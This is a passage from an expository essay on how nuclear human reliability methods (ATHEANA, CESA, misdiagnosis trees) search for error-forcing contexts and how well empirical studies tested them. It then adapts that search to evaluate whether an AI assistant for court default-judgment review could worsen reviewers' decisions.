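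Analysts use a second list to examine individual readings, asking, for example, whether a change could be too small or too slow to notice, whether a reading could make the accident look like a more familiar one, and whether two readings could call for opposite actions. Forester, Bley and colleagues, in *A Description of the Revised ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis)*, describe the underlying problem as a "mismatch", for instance between how a plant behaves and what its operators have learned to expect. Operators who respond correctly to the accident they think they are facing can then disable equipment they need for the real one.

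The other half of the search concerns the crew. Nobody knows who will be on duty when an accident happens, so analysts treat differences between crews as random. Crews may differ in how closely they follow procedures, how often they stop to compare observations, which displays they prefer and how much they let individuals act alone. Night shifts may also have fewer people. Averaging over all crews would hide the risk from a working style that is dangerous only in certain accidents.

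### Ice on the roof

In the valve example, the guide words "as well as" lead the analysts to ask what would happen if there were ice or snow on the roof, as the NRC assumes there is for about 25% of the year. The person sent to close the valve would have to move carefully and might fall.

The analysts also consider differences between crews. In the example, most crews contact that person while still working through the first emergency procedure. About 20% wait until they reach the relevant step in a later procedure, which can use up 10 to 15 of the 30 minutes.

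Each problem reduces the time to spare, and together they might leave too little. If the weather doesn't affect which crew is working, both occur in 5% of such accidents (0.25 × 0.20). The analysts therefore combine them into one deviation scenario.

They use four criteria to decide which deviations to keep:

- The conditions in the deviation should make an error much more likely. Here, ice and a late call both use up the same limited time.
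- The crew should be unlikely to correct the error before it does harm. The analysts in the example found no relevant way to recover.
- The deviation should be common enough to matter. A rare indicator fault combined with the slowest crew and a further equipment failure might be very confusing, but too improbable to add much risk.
- Analysts should merge deviations that affect the crew in similar ways.

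Without this screening, the work would quickly become unmanageable, because analysts have to make a separate estimate for every unsafe action in every context. Sixteen deviations with one unsafe action each would require 17 estimates, including one for the nominal scenario.

Analysts separately judge whether a crew could recover from an error. They ask what the crew could do to correct it, how much time they would have, what would alert them, and whether they would have enough people and tools. The NRC warns analysts against optimism, because a situation misleading enough to cause an error may also prevent people from noticing it. At Three Mile Island, people from outside the crew eventually identified the right response.

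### From contexts to probabilities

To calculate the overall probability of failure in an accident *S*, analysts multiply the probability of each context by the probability of each unsafe action in that context, and add up the results:

P(failure | *S*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> P(context<sub>*i*</sub> | *S*) × P(unsafe action<sub>*j*</sub> | context<sub>*i*</sub>, *S*)

The contexts include the nominal one. The valve example has two contexts and one unsafe action, so the sum has two terms. The NRC gives no error probabilities for it, but suppose the chance of failing to close the valve in time is 0.01 in the nominal context and 0.5 when there is ice on the roof and a methodical crew on duty.

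| Context | Share of accidents | Probability of failure (invented) | Contribution | Share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 95% | 0.01 | 0.0095 | 28% |
| Ice and a methodical crew | 5% | 0.5 | 0.0250 | 72% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.0345 | 100% |

The context that arises in one accident out of 20 accounts for about 72% of the risk. An analyst who examined only the nominal scenario would estimate the probability of failure at 1%, when it is really about 3.5%.

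The NRC makes the same point with another invented example. The main and backup water supplies both fail, which happens about once in 100,000 years of operation. In the nominal context, the crew fails to start emergency cooling 0.5% of the time. But half of these accidents involve distracting alarms, and a quarter of crews are methodical. In the 12.5% of cases where both are true, the crew fails 30% of the time. This context alone contributes about seven times as much risk as the analysts would have estimated from the nominal context.

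The result depends on how the analysts divide up the contexts. The calculation for the valve treats the other 95% of accidents as nominal, but 20% of all accidents would involve ice and a fast crew, and 15% a clear roof and a methodical crew. If the probability of failure in each of those two situations were 0.05 instead of 0.01, the total would rise from 0.0345 to 0.0485. The combination of ice and a methodical crew would then account for 52% of the risk, and the two single deviations for another 36%. Analysts who kept only the worst combination would miss about 29% of the risk.

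### Where the probabilities come from

Analysts can often estimate how common a context is from plant records and data on equipment failures. They rarely have data on how often crews err in that context, so they rely on expert judgement. The NRC recommends gathering three to six people in one room, including operators if possible, with a facilitator who understands how people misjudge probabilities.

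The facilitator asks first for evidence, such as what crews have done in simulators, and only later for numbers. The wording of a question also affects the answer. An operator asked about the chance of failing to start a pump will explain why that could never happen, but may not start the pump when given a set of readings and asked what to do next.

When the experts have agreed on the evidence, they discuss how difficult the action would be and convert their answer into a probability of failure. They start from a scale on which "likely" to fail corresponds to about 0.5, "infrequently" to 0.1, "unlikely" to 0.01 and "extremely unlikely" to 0.001. Each expert gives the highest plausible value, then the lowest, and then the most likely one. This order is meant to keep them from settling on a single number too early, since people usually underestimate their uncertainty. The NRC cites research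 in which ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time missed it about half the time. The group then discusses its estimates and combines them into one distribution, which is wider if the experts disagree.

This procedure shows the experts' reasoning but does not check their estimates against actual crew failure rates. The result can be very sensitive to those estimates. If the experts put the chance of failure on an icy roof with a methodical crew at 0.1 instead of 0.5, that context would account for 34% of the risk instead of 72%. A rough estimate may still be enough to decide which contexts deserve a closer look. With a nominal failure probability of 0.01, the 5% context accounts for most of the risk if its failure probability is above 0.19.

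### Two critical reviews

Four specialists reviewed a draft of ATHEANA in Seattle in June 1998. The method's developers, Forester, Ramey-Smith and colleagues, published the criticisms and their replies in *Discussion of Comments from a Peer Review*. All four reviewers thought that the method made a significant contribution, especially on errors of commission. But one called it "very cumbersome and presumably very costly", and described its probability estimates as weak and too dependent on expert judgement. The criticisms also included doubt that power companies would make such an effort just for the qualitative results, which they might be able to get more efficiently in other ways.

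One reviewer argued that some of the most important unsafe actions probably result from subtle interactions between the plant and the people running it, which even a good team with plenty of time would find very hard to imagine. The comments also included a suggestion to separate the search from the rest of the method and make it simpler to use, which could help anyone who wants to find dangerous situations without calculating a probability for each.

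The peer review and a trial at a power plant also showed that the instructions left too much to the analysts' inspiration. Forester and colleagues admit that there were too many places where "and then a miracle has to occur". They added four kinds of search, in which analysts would use guide words, examine the decision points in procedures, look for equipment failures with a shared cause in supporting systems, and consult tables of other possible problems. The revised method appeared in the NRC's *Technical Basis and Implementation Guidelines for A Technique for Human Event Analysis* in May 2000.

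The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed this revision in December 1999. It concluded that the qualitative part was achieving its purpose, but that the probability estimates still needed significant development. The search required a large team of specialists in several fields, and the committee worried that the cost would discourage people from trying it. Many human actions did not need such detailed treatment, but the method had no screening step to identify those that did.

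The committee was also unconvinced that the extra work produced better results. In a trial analysis of a fire, ATHEANA showed no clear advantage over simpler methods, and the analysts had not explicitly identified the error-forcing contexts on which the method is supposed to depend. The committee also objected to the term "error-forcing context", because the report defined it as a context in which error is likely but elsewhere allowed for contexts that made error no more likely than usual. The committee wanted a different name and more trial applications. It also wanted explicit attention to safety culture, because operators sometimes have to weigh safety against the cost of shutting down a plant.

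### How far the 2007 guide answered them

The NRC dealt most fully with the lack of screening. Its 2007 guide includes the four criteria for deviations and advises analysts on when to use ATHEANA. They should prioritize human failures that strongly affect the plant's overall risk or the uncertainty about it. If a simpler method already puts the chance of failure above about 30%, finding an even worse context adds little.

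The guide also has a new procedure for estimating probabilities, which draws on work on earthquake risk that the committee had recommended. The estimates still depend on expert judgement, but analysts now have to record the evidence behind them.

The guide only partly reduces the work the method requires. A human reliability specialist and a risk modeller can do much of the analysis and call in others as needed. But the recommended team still includes an operator, a trainer and an expert on the physics of the plant, and preferably someone responsible for emergency procedures. A group of experts must also meet to discuss every probability. The guide does not estimate how many hours an analysis takes.

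Some criticisms remain unanswered. The NRC kept the term "error-forcing context" and now defines it as a situation in which unsafe actions are "more likely", but the formula in the guide applies the term even to the nominal context. The 16 factors include the attitudes and habits of crews but not safety culture. The instructions still cover only what operators do after an accident has begun, although the committee had also wanted the method to cover routine work that could cause one.

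Later work only partly met the committee's demand for more applications. The study of pressurized thermal shock helped the NRC conclude that it could relax a safety rule without adding significant risk. But the guide says that analysts had used ATHEANA only a limited number of times. It also says that the method's main promised advantage, capturing risk that other analyses miss, depends on whether analysts can usually find error-forcing contexts that are not too unlikely.

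The guide's numerical examples compare ATHEANA with an analysis of the nominal scenario alone, which is an easy standard to beat. They do not show whether a simpler method, or one that starts from a harmful action and looks for situations that would make it tempting, would also have found the icy roof and the methodical crew. Because the examples are invented, they also cannot show whether real crews make the errors that analysts predict.

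## Do the nuclear search methods find the errors that happen?

Researchers could test a search method by asking analysts to list the situations in a plant that they expect to mislead operators. They could then put crews through those situations in a simulator, along with others the analysts considered safe, and compare how often the crews made mistakes. None of the main studies of these methods did this. Some showed that analysts can carry out a search and find plausible errors. Others compared analysts' predictions with the behaviour of real crews, but only in situations the organisers had already chosen.

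### Searching from the action to the accident

ATHEANA analysts start with an accident and ask how it could lead a crew to do something harmful. In the late 1990s, the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, developed a method that runs the other way, CESA (Commission Errors Search and Assessment). Its analysts start with an action that operators sometimes have to take, then look for accidents in which the same action would do harm. He, Andersson and colleagues (2018), in *Errors of Commission in HRA*, describe four steps:

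1. List the main actions that the plant's procedures require in an emergency.
2. Work out which of these could disable an important system if operators took them at the wrong time.
3. Look for specific accidents in which such an action would be wrong but could seem to be required.
4. Examine each of these situations in detail and estimate the probability of the error.

The accident at Three Mile Island shows how this could work. Operators sometimes have to stop the emergency injection of cooling water, so "stop the injection" goes on the list. Injection protects the core after a leak, so the analysts look for leaks in which the instruments indicate that the reactor already has plenty of water. One is a leak through the pressurizer's relief valve, which made the water level in the pressurizer rise during the accident.

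A plant's procedures contain a limited number of actions, so the analysts can finish the list. They shorten it with the plant's risk model, which shows how much the loss of each system would add to the overall risk.

### Following the crew's diagnosis

Analysts use a third method, misdiagnosis tree analysis, to look for ways a crew could mistake one accident for another. In *Human Errors of Commission from the Failure in Event Diagnosis*, Kim, Jung and Park (2003) designed it for plants where the crew identifies an accident by working through a fixed series of checks. Analysts draw the checks as a branching tree. At each branch, they consider three reasons the crew could take the wrong turn: the plant behaves in a way the check doesn't allow for, an instrument has failed, or the operators misread the information or misapply the rule. The analysts discard as too unlikely any path that requires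 two instrument failures, or an instrument failure and an operator error. For each wrong diagnosis that remains, they work out what the crew would do next.

In one worked case, water escapes through a pressurizer valve into a drain tank. The pressure and radiation in the surrounding building can stay normal until the tank bursts, so the crew could conclude that there is no leak and stop the emergency injection.

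*Review of advances in human reliability analysis of errors of commission* (Reer, 2008) shows how analysts later added probabilities. In that example, a crew mistakes a small leak of cooling water for an excessive demand for steam. On the most likely path, the leak has to be small enough for the water to seem safely below boiling point, which is true of about two-thirds of small leaks. The steam pressure is certain to be falling, which also fits the wrong diagnosis. Finally, the crew has to misread a rule that combines "not" with "and" or "or", and the method gives this a probability of 0.6%. The path therefore has a probability of 0.667 × 1 × 0.006, or 0.4%.

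All the paths to this wrong diagnosis add up to 0.64%. Without the assumed rates of operator error, the total would be 0.03%, so about 96% of the estimate depends on them. These rates come from expert judgement and an older method, and Reer doubts that older figures of this kind apply to decision errors.

### What each search can miss

CESA's main weakness is that its list of actions comes from emergency procedures, so analysts can miss other actions that operators take. Reer warns analysts to watch for actions that are familiar to operators but appear in no procedure. For example, a hypothetical crew that often restarts a pump by hand after false alarms might do the same in a real accident and damage the pump. If no emergency procedure mentions restarting it, the action is not on the analysts' list. Reer also advises particular care with errors that disable safety functions that operators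 have to start themselves.

Most of the errors that analysts have predicted, with any method, involve stopping or blocking something, and only a few involve starting something. This could mean that stopping a safety system is more dangerous, or that analysts have looked harder for that mistake.

ATHEANA analysts depend less on procedures, because they also ask about habits and informal rules. But they may focus on a context that is too unusual. Reer criticises an early worked example in which the main supply of water to the steam generators fails and operators then wrongly reduce or stop the backup supply. The analysts considered a single context, in which the crew is worried about cooling the reactor too fast and several water-level gauges fail. They gave the worry a probability of 10% and the gauge failures a probability of one in a million, which together make one in ten million. With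 a 50% chance of error in that context, the estimated probability of the mistake is one in 20 million.

Yet operators at two American plants, Trojan and Davis-Besse, impaired this kind of cooling when the gauges were available. If crews with working gauges made the mistake only once in 1,000 such accidents, the true probability would be 20,000 times the estimate. Reer notes that this example may not represent what ATHEANA can do, and the NRC's 2007 guide does tell analysts to include the nominal context.

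In a Japanese trial, ATHEANA analysts found a much more ordinary problem. They examined an emergency in which operators cool the reactor by pumping water in and letting it escape through a valve, and asked what could lead them to close the valve too soon. The failure of one of three water-level gauges would be enough, and the analysts expected this in about 9% of such emergencies. With a 50% chance of error when the gauge fails, operators would make the error in 4.4% of these emergencies, before allowing for crews who notice and correct it. A British analysis of a similar error at another plant had estimated 2% without considering a misleading gauge.

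No search will find every error. Podofillini and Dang observe that errors of commission often result from very specific combinations of factors, which are hard to guess in advance. MERMOS, a French method, therefore adds a probability of 0.003% to 0.03% for failures that the analysts cannot imagine. Reer welcomes the idea but points out that any particular figure is difficult to justify.

### The Swiss pilot studies

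The Paul Scherrer Institute first tried CESA on a pressurized water reactor, the type at Three Mile Island. The search covered accidents that begin inside the plant while it is running at full power. *The CESA method and its application in a plant-specific pilot study* (Reer, Dang and Hirschberg, 2004) reports that the search was feasible and identified plausible situations in which operators could take a harmful action. It gives preliminary estimates for four of these situations.

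| Wrong action | Accident | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the emergency injection of water | Leak of cooling water | 0.0064% |
| Reducing or stopping the water supply to the steam generators and preventing its restart | Impaired equipment cooling | 0.062% |
| Cutting off the cooling water to the reactor's main pumps | Loss of AC power | 0.11% |
| Starting one of the main pumps | Impaired equipment cooling | 1.2% |

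According to Reer, the last error is the most likely because the procedure could mislead the crew and preventing a steam bubble would give them a good reason to want the pump running. But starting it could damage its seals and cause a leak.

The probabilities come mostly from THERP, a 1983 handbook of human error rates. The researchers had to adapt these rates with their own judgement to cover influences such as conflicting goals. Reer and colleagues acknowledge that CESA's search covers only some types of errors of commission.

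The second plant was a boiling water reactor. *A pilot study for errors of commission for a boiling water reactor* (Podofillini, Dang and colleagues, 2013) used CESA to search for errors but estimated their probabilities with ATHEANA's expert procedure, drawing on interviews with the plant's staff. It found that the most important errors of commission contributed about as much to the plant's risk as the most important errors of omission.

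The Swiss nuclear regulator gives a less striking account of what appears to be the same study. According to ENSI's *HRA*, the researchers identified six actions that operators could take wrongly. Some were about as important as actions already in the plant's risk model, but the six together only slightly affected the estimated frequency of core damage. The regulator saw no reason to improve the emergency procedures in these cases. Both accounts can be right if operator errors of either kind contribute little to the plant's total risk.

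Podofillini and colleagues therefore show that an analysis limited to omissions can miss errors that experts consider equally important. Nobody compared the experts' estimates with what crews actually do, so the study does not show that crews make those errors as often as the experts think.

A third Swiss pilot study followed, on another boiling water reactor. Few analysts elsewhere have searched for these errors. In 2017, He and colleagues asked nuclear plants and technical organisations how they treat harmful actions taken after an accident has begun. Of the 17 that answered this question, four explicitly included such actions and their consequences in their risk models. Seven allowed for the actions when estimating error probabilities, though it was unclear whether they considered the consequences, and six left the actions out. He and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how much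 it matters that most methods do not search for these errors.

### Testing the methods on past events

One way to check a method is to apply it to a past accident. A joint Swiss–German project chose the 1985 event at Davis-Besse, in which the plant lost the water supply to its steam generators and some of the operators' actions made the situation worse. The researchers applied five methods, not including CESA, to scenarios based on this event: ATHEANA, CREAM, CAHR, CODA and a screening method named after the Dutch plant at Borssele.

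Each of the five methods searched in several ways, such as starting from a task, an action, a failed system or an accident scenario. The researchers suggested combining the different approaches, so that analysts would search both backwards from equipment failures and forwards from the actions that operators learn from training and procedures. Keeping the work manageable would be difficult.

They also found that some errors are easier to estimate than others. If the instruments point strongly to the wrong action, operators will probably take it, so analysts mainly need to know how often the instruments would do that, which engineers can work out. If the situation is only moderately confusing, analysts still have to estimate how people will decide.

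But the researchers chose Davis-Besse because the errors there were already known. The exercise therefore shows how each method would describe such errors, but not whether analysts would have found them beforehand.

The same is true of *Analysis of recent operational events involving inappropriate actions* (Podofillini, Reer and Dang, 2021). They applied the list of factors from CESA-Q, the part of CESA that analysts use to estimate probabilities, to real events between 2000 and 2016. They traced the inappropriate decisions mostly to procedures, the design of displays and controls, experience and training. This supports the choice of factors on the list.

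### Comparing predictions with real crews

A stronger test is to have analysts make their predictions without knowing what the crews did. The largest such test took place at a research simulator in Halden, Norway, and the NRC published the overall results in *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014). Fourteen licensed crews, all from one plant, each went through four simulated accidents. Thirteen teams of analysts, using various methods, predicted how the crews would perform. The experimenters analysed the crews' performance without seeing the predictions, and the group that assessed the predictions finished reviewing them before it learned the results.

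Two of the accidents began with a burst tube in a steam generator, and two with a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. One accident in each pair was simple and the other was more complex. In the simple version of the burst tube, all 14 crews identified the damaged steam generator and isolated it. In the complex version, radiation readings that would normally help crews identify the damaged generator were missing, and seven of the 14 crews failed.

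In the complex version of the other accident, two of the three steam generator level readings were wrong, which hid the signal to start emergency cooling. The crews would have had enough time if they had noticed the signal. Some had the water level trends on display but were too absorbed in restoring the water supply to question them.

These results support ATHEANA's premise that conditions can make a trained crew much more likely to fail at a task it normally manages. Some of the teams' explanations were also good. He and colleagues report that the ATHEANA team's account of what could go wrong matched what the crews did in most of the more difficult cases.

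The probabilities were much less reliable. The NRC reports that estimates for the same failure varied significantly from one method to another, although all the teams had the same detailed description. Some estimates were too low for the hardest tasks. Many analyses ranked the tasks in the wrong order of difficulty, and some gave probabilities that differed by less than a factor of ten for tasks of very different difficulty. No method consistently overestimated or underestimated the probabilities, so an organisation could not correct for the error by choosing a method known to give high estimates.

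Some teams of analysts correctly identified what would make a task difficult but did not raise their estimate of the probability of failure accordingly. Others concentrated on the crew's first diagnosis and paid too little attention to the decisions operators keep making as they work through a procedure. Analysts also tended to assume that detailed procedures would make all crews act alike, but the crews differed considerably.

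Every crew that failed to start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry still started it before the core would have been damaged. Most of the teams had been too pessimistic, expecting that such a crew would be likely to fail again. The usual way of calculating such follow-on failures does not account for the new information the crews had by then.

Fourteen crews are enough to recognise a very difficult task but not to check a small probability. If the crews' results are independent, seven failures out of 14 are compatible with a true failure rate of anywhere between about 23% and 77%. Zero failures out of 14 are compatible with any rate up to about 23%, so the study could hardly distinguish an estimate of 1% from one of 0.01%.

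### Did anyone test the search?

The international study did not test whether analysts can find dangerous situations. Its organisers wrote the scenarios and defined the failures, and the teams then estimated how likely those failures were. Lois, Dang and colleagues (2009) state in *International HRA Empirical Study*, a report on the first phase, that the teams analysed "predefined human actions". The only part of CESA in the study was CESA-Q, which does not include the search. ENSI drew on Halden data when it found that CESA predicted the influences on crews well, and that finding is also about CESA-Q.

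The failures that the NRC describes are also mostly failures to do something required, such as isolating a steam generator or starting emergency cooling in time. However, ATHEANA and CESA were meant to find harmful actions.

The closest thing to a test of the search is the design of the scenarios. The designers expected the missing radiation readings to make the task harder, and half the crews failed at something all of them had managed in the simple version. This shows that people who know a plant well can construct a situation that misleads its operators. But the designers needed only a few hard scenarios for an experiment, so their success does not show how many other dangerous situations they would have missed. It also does not show that analysts following ATHEANA or CESA would have thought of this one.

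### How much depends on the analyst

In the international study, only one method was used by more than one team, so it was hard to tell whether a poor prediction came from the method or from the people using it. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes a follow-up at an American plant's simulator that addressed this problem. Several teams used each of four methods (ATHEANA, ASEP, SPAR-H, and a combination of CBDT and HCR/ORE) to predict how crews would perform in three accident scenarios. Unlike the earlier teams, they could visit the plant and interview its staff, as analysts normally would.

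The follow-up largely confirmed the earlier findings about the methods' strengths and weaknesses. It also showed that teams using the same method could reach different results. The teams examined the tasks in different depth, estimated the tasks' complexity and duration differently, and formed different impressions from interviews with the plant's trainers. They also differed on which performance-shaping factor to use for a particular problem and when to assume that a crew would correct its own mistake.

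Better instructions could reduce some of these differences. ATHEANA may be especially hard to standardise because it relies more on the skill of its users than on forms and templates. He and colleagues warn that its probability estimates would be very difficult to reproduce, because another group of experts might judge the same situation very differently.

The follow-up also compared predictions for failures that its organisers had defined. None of these studies tested whether several teams searching the same plant independently with one method would list the same situations. The review *Identifying human failure events for human reliability analysis* finds that the way analysts identify failures varies significantly between methods, which makes the methods' results hard to compare even before anyone estimates a probability.

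### What the newer methods kept

The NRC has since developed a family of methods called IDHEAS (Integrated Human Event Analysis System). Like ATHEANA, they require analysts to describe the accident and the conditions affecting the crew before estimating a probability. But they replace ATHEANA's expert panel with a more standardised way of calculating the probability from those conditions, which should make the results easier to reproduce.

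They also give the search for deviations a smaller role. A worked example of one version, IDHEAS-ECA, starts from a failure already in the plant's risk model, in which operators do not start cooling the reactor by pumping water in and letting it escape. The NRC's standard models assign this failure a probability of 2% at every pressurized water reactor in almost every scenario. IDHEAS-ECA lets analysts replace that average with an estimate for a particular situation, but they have to think of the situation first.

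A preliminary test of another version, IDHEAS At-Power, examined whether the method's instructions were practical and led different analysts to consistent results. The analysts worked on three accident scenarios, two of them adapted from the American simulator study, and were again given the failures to assess.

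## How would such a search be run on a person working with an AI?

An evaluator can adapt the nuclear search to AI assistance by adding a comparison with people who work unaided. The adapted procedure has eight steps:

1. Name the decision and the harmful outcome.
2. Describe the nominal scenario, in which the case, the AI, the person and the working conditions are all as expected.
3. List the vulnerabilities that the nominal scenario keeps harmless.
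4. Apply guide words to the case, the AI's output, the person and the working conditions.
5. Screen the contexts that result.
6. Test each surviving context with and without assistance, on matched cases.
7. Confirm any degradation with new participants.
8. Repair the problem and test again.

People who know the work and the tool can carry out the first five steps without an experiment. Each step has a precedent in nuclear analysis or in uplift studies, though the combination is untested. A tool for reviewing court cases can illustrate the steps, because its average effect is good and its design is public.

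### A court tool with a good average effect

When a person is sued over a debt and does not respond, the creditor can ask the court for a default judgment, a ruling without a trial. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County review as many as 30,000 of these requests a year, spending about four minutes on each and checking more than a dozen legal requirements. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt cases, so this review is often a defendant's only protection.

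*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had ruled for companies that buy unpaid debts. Of these, 4% had a defect that should have prevented the judgment, another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have had to correct first.

The researchers then built an assistant for the reviewers. For each requirement, the software retrieves four or ten pages of the filing, and a language model (GPT-4.1) picks out relevant quotations and tables. The software checks that these passages appear in the filing. The model then uses the passages to write a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation and links to the passages.

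To test it, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. The next table compares 204 reviews in each condition. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

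| Requirement | Unaided accuracy | Aided accuracy | AI alone | Defects caught, unaided → aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 88% | 87% | 29 → 31 of 32 |
| Balance owed | 86% | 95% | 94% | 11 → 12 of 14 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 13 → 12 of 19 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 3 → 3 of 6 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | No defects |
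| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | No defects |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 11 → 17 of 18 |

Accuracy did not degrade on any requirement. Aided reviewers did slightly worse than the AI alone at judging whether the request matches the complaint, which is a shortfall. Reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on requirements that unaided reviewers judged correctly.

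Much of the improvement came from fewer needless rejections. When checking the date of last payment, aided reviewers made about 21 more correct decisions than unaided ones. Judging from the published figures, about 19 of these came from rejecting fewer valid claims and only two from catching more defects. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that the assistant protects defendants than the accuracy figures suggest. It also included no cases with a missing declaration or missing proof of agreement, so it could not test whether aided reviewers would notice those defects.

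### The decision, the normal case and its weak points

Here, the reviewer decides whether a request satisfies each legal requirement. The search should look for cases in which the reviewer passes a defective request and someone loses wages over a debt that the court should not have enforced. A needless rejection also matters, but the company can usually correct the filing and try again.

In the nominal scenario, the filing is about 55 pages long and complete when the software processes it. The software reads the scanned pages correctly, and the pages it retrieves contain all the relevant evidence. The reviewer opens each cited passage and has enough time to look further if something seems wrong.

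An evaluator would then look for weaknesses in the tool and the way people use it. Several follow from the published design:

- The citations show what the software retrieved, so a reviewer who checks only them will not see contrary evidence elsewhere in the filing.
- The software checks that a quotation exists, but this does not establish that the quotation supports the recommendation.
- Some steps reuse information from earlier ones. A wrong account number could therefore produce several wrong recommendations that agree with each other.
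- Opening a citation is much quicker than searching 55 pages, and most recommendations are right. A busy reviewer has little reason to search.

Evaluators should also watch reviewers at work, because people cannot always predict their own behaviour. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but did so in a simulator.

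### Eight candidate contexts

The evaluator now applies the guide words to each part of the context. The results below are examples inferred from the tool's design, and there is no evidence that any of them has misled a reviewer.

| Part of the context | Guide word | Candidate context |
|---|---|---|
| Case | No | The document proving one sale of the debt is missing, and the assistant cites the company's own statement that it owns the debt |
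| Case | Late | The company files an amended complaint after the software has processed the original |
| Case | Less | A faint scan leads the software to misread a digit in a date |
| AI output | Part of | The retrieved pages support the claim, but a page that contradicts it is not among them |
| AI output | Reversed | The cited passage supports the opposite of the recommendation |
| AI output | Repeated | The software picks the wrong account number and uses it for several requirements |
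| Person | Longer | The reviewer has seen months of correct recommendations before a wrong one |
| Working conditions | Quicker | The reviewer has four minutes for the case instead of ten |

The nuclear screening criteria (likely error, little chance of recovery, frequency and overlap) still apply. A search for situations where AI assistance makes decisions worse needs one more criterion, that an unaided person would probably do better.

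That criterion changes how the evaluator treats time pressure. A nuclear analyst would keep the four-minute review because haste makes errors more likely. But haste also hurts unaided reviewers, who have to find everything themselves, so the assistant might help most when time is short. The evaluator should therefore apply the four-minute limit in every test instead of treating it as a separate context. Every test should also follow months of correct recommendations, since that history does no harm until the AI makes a mistake.

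An amended complaint does not require an experiment either, because the software can compare the date of the latest filing with the date of its own analysis and withdraw outdated recommendations. The faint scan has low priority because the reviewer can open the original page, and unaided reviewers have to read the same scan too.

A citation that supports the opposite conclusion is probably easier to catch than one that leaves out part of the evidence. In the dermatology experiment, physicians seldom gave up a right answer unless a cited passage seemed to support the AI's wrong one. This is weak evidence from another field, but it is enough to justify testing incomplete citations first.

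Three contexts remain: the missing proof of sale, the wrong account number and the contradictory page that the software does not retrieve. The contradictory page is the best place to start because the citation is genuine and supports the recommendation, so a reviewer could check it and be reassured. A reviewer without the software has to search the filing and might find the contradiction.

### Testing one context

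Suppose a complaint gives a date of last payment within the four-year limit for suing, and an account statement seems to confirm it. A later page shows that the last real payment was two years earlier, so the claim was filed too late. The software retrieves the statement but not the later page, and the assistant marks the time limit as satisfied.

The evaluator can estimate how often this happens without recruiting anyone, by running the software on old filings with known contradictions and counting how often the contradictory page is missing from the retrieved pages. Worledge and colleagues say retrieval failures were rare in the 20 cases they used for development. But even zero failures in 20 cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%, and the rate could be higher in unusually long filings.

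The evaluator saves two sets of recommendations for each contradictory filing. One comes from the software as it normally runs, which does not retrieve the contradictory page, and the other comes from a version made to retrieve it. The evaluator then randomly assigns each reviewer to one of three groups, which work without assistance, with the incomplete recommendations, or with the complete ones. All three groups review the same filings. Unaided reviewers have the whole filing regardless of what the software retrieves, so one unaided group provides the baseline for both kinds of assistance.

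Most of the filings should be ordinary, including many with valid claims. Otherwise reviewers would learn to expect contradictions, and a group that rejected everything would score very well. Reviewers should be court staff or trained clerks who have used the assistant for some time, and they should have about four minutes per case. The evaluator should count unfinished answers separately. Worledge and colleagues counted them as "satisfied", which marks a slow reviewer right on a valid claim and wrong on a defective one.

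The results might look like this:

| Group | Late claims caught (invented) |
|---|---|
| No assistance | 70% |
| Assistance with the contradictory page | 85% |
| Assistance without the contradictory page | 45% |

The incomplete recommendations cause a loss of 25 points and the complete ones a gain of 15, so the break-even formula gives 15 / (15 + 25), or 37.5%. If the software misses the contradictory page in more than 37.5% of the filings that contain one, reviewers will catch fewer of these late claims with the assistant than without it. The failure rate across all filings could be low even then, because most filings contain no contradiction to miss.

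If the evaluator tests several contexts and picks the one with the largest loss, luck has probably exaggerated that loss. The evaluator therefore settles the definition of the context and the measure of success, then repeats the comparison with new reviewers and new filings.

A confirmed problem may have several fixes. The software could search every page for payment dates, display how much of the filing it has searched, or withhold its recommendation until the reviewer has entered a date. The evaluator should test the fix on the ordinary filings as well as the contradictory ones, because reviewers may soon click past a warning that appears on every case, and a forced search could use up the time the assistant saves.

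### Starting from the reviewer's actions

Most of these contexts lead a reviewer to pass something defective, because the evaluator started with a sound filing and asked how it could go wrong. Swiss analysts using CESA would start with the actions a reviewer can take and ask when each would do harm. That produces a different set:

- **Rejecting a requirement** does harm if the claim is valid. The assistant could cause this by failing to retrieve the proof and reporting that there is none.
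- **Reducing the amount** does harm if the company asked for the right sum. With the assistant, reviewers caught many more excessive requests, but they accepted a slightly smaller share of correct ones (91% instead of 93%).
- **Asking for a correction** does harm if no correction could save the claim. A reviewer might accept the assistant's advice about a wrong address and never notice that the debt is too old.
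- **Passing the assistant's explanation to a judge** does harm if the judge takes it for the reviewer's own analysis and assumes that someone has checked the evidence.

The last action is not on the checklist that Worledge and colleagues gave their reviewers, so an evaluator who listed only official actions would miss it, just as nuclear analysts can miss habits that aren't in any emergency procedure. Watching reviewers finish a case and hand it over would help the evaluator notice it. Using both searches takes little work, since neither requires an experiment until after the screening.

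### What has to change from nuclear practice

The largest change to ATHEANA is the addition of an unaided control. ATHEANA analysts look for high error rates, but a high error rate alone does not show that the assistant makes decisions worse. If reviewers miss 40% of defects in faint scans with or without the assistant, the court has a serious problem with scans, but the assistant did not cause it. If they miss 10% of another kind of defect unaided and 25% with the assistant, the assistant is making their decisions worse, even though they miss a smaller share of these defects than of those in faint scans.

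An unaided control is harder to arrange once people depend on a tool, as METR found when programmers refused to work without AI. Staff at the Los Angeles court, where Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study, still review cases without the assistant. Testing them unaided on a fixed set of filings before the study begins would provide a baseline that the court might not be able to get later.

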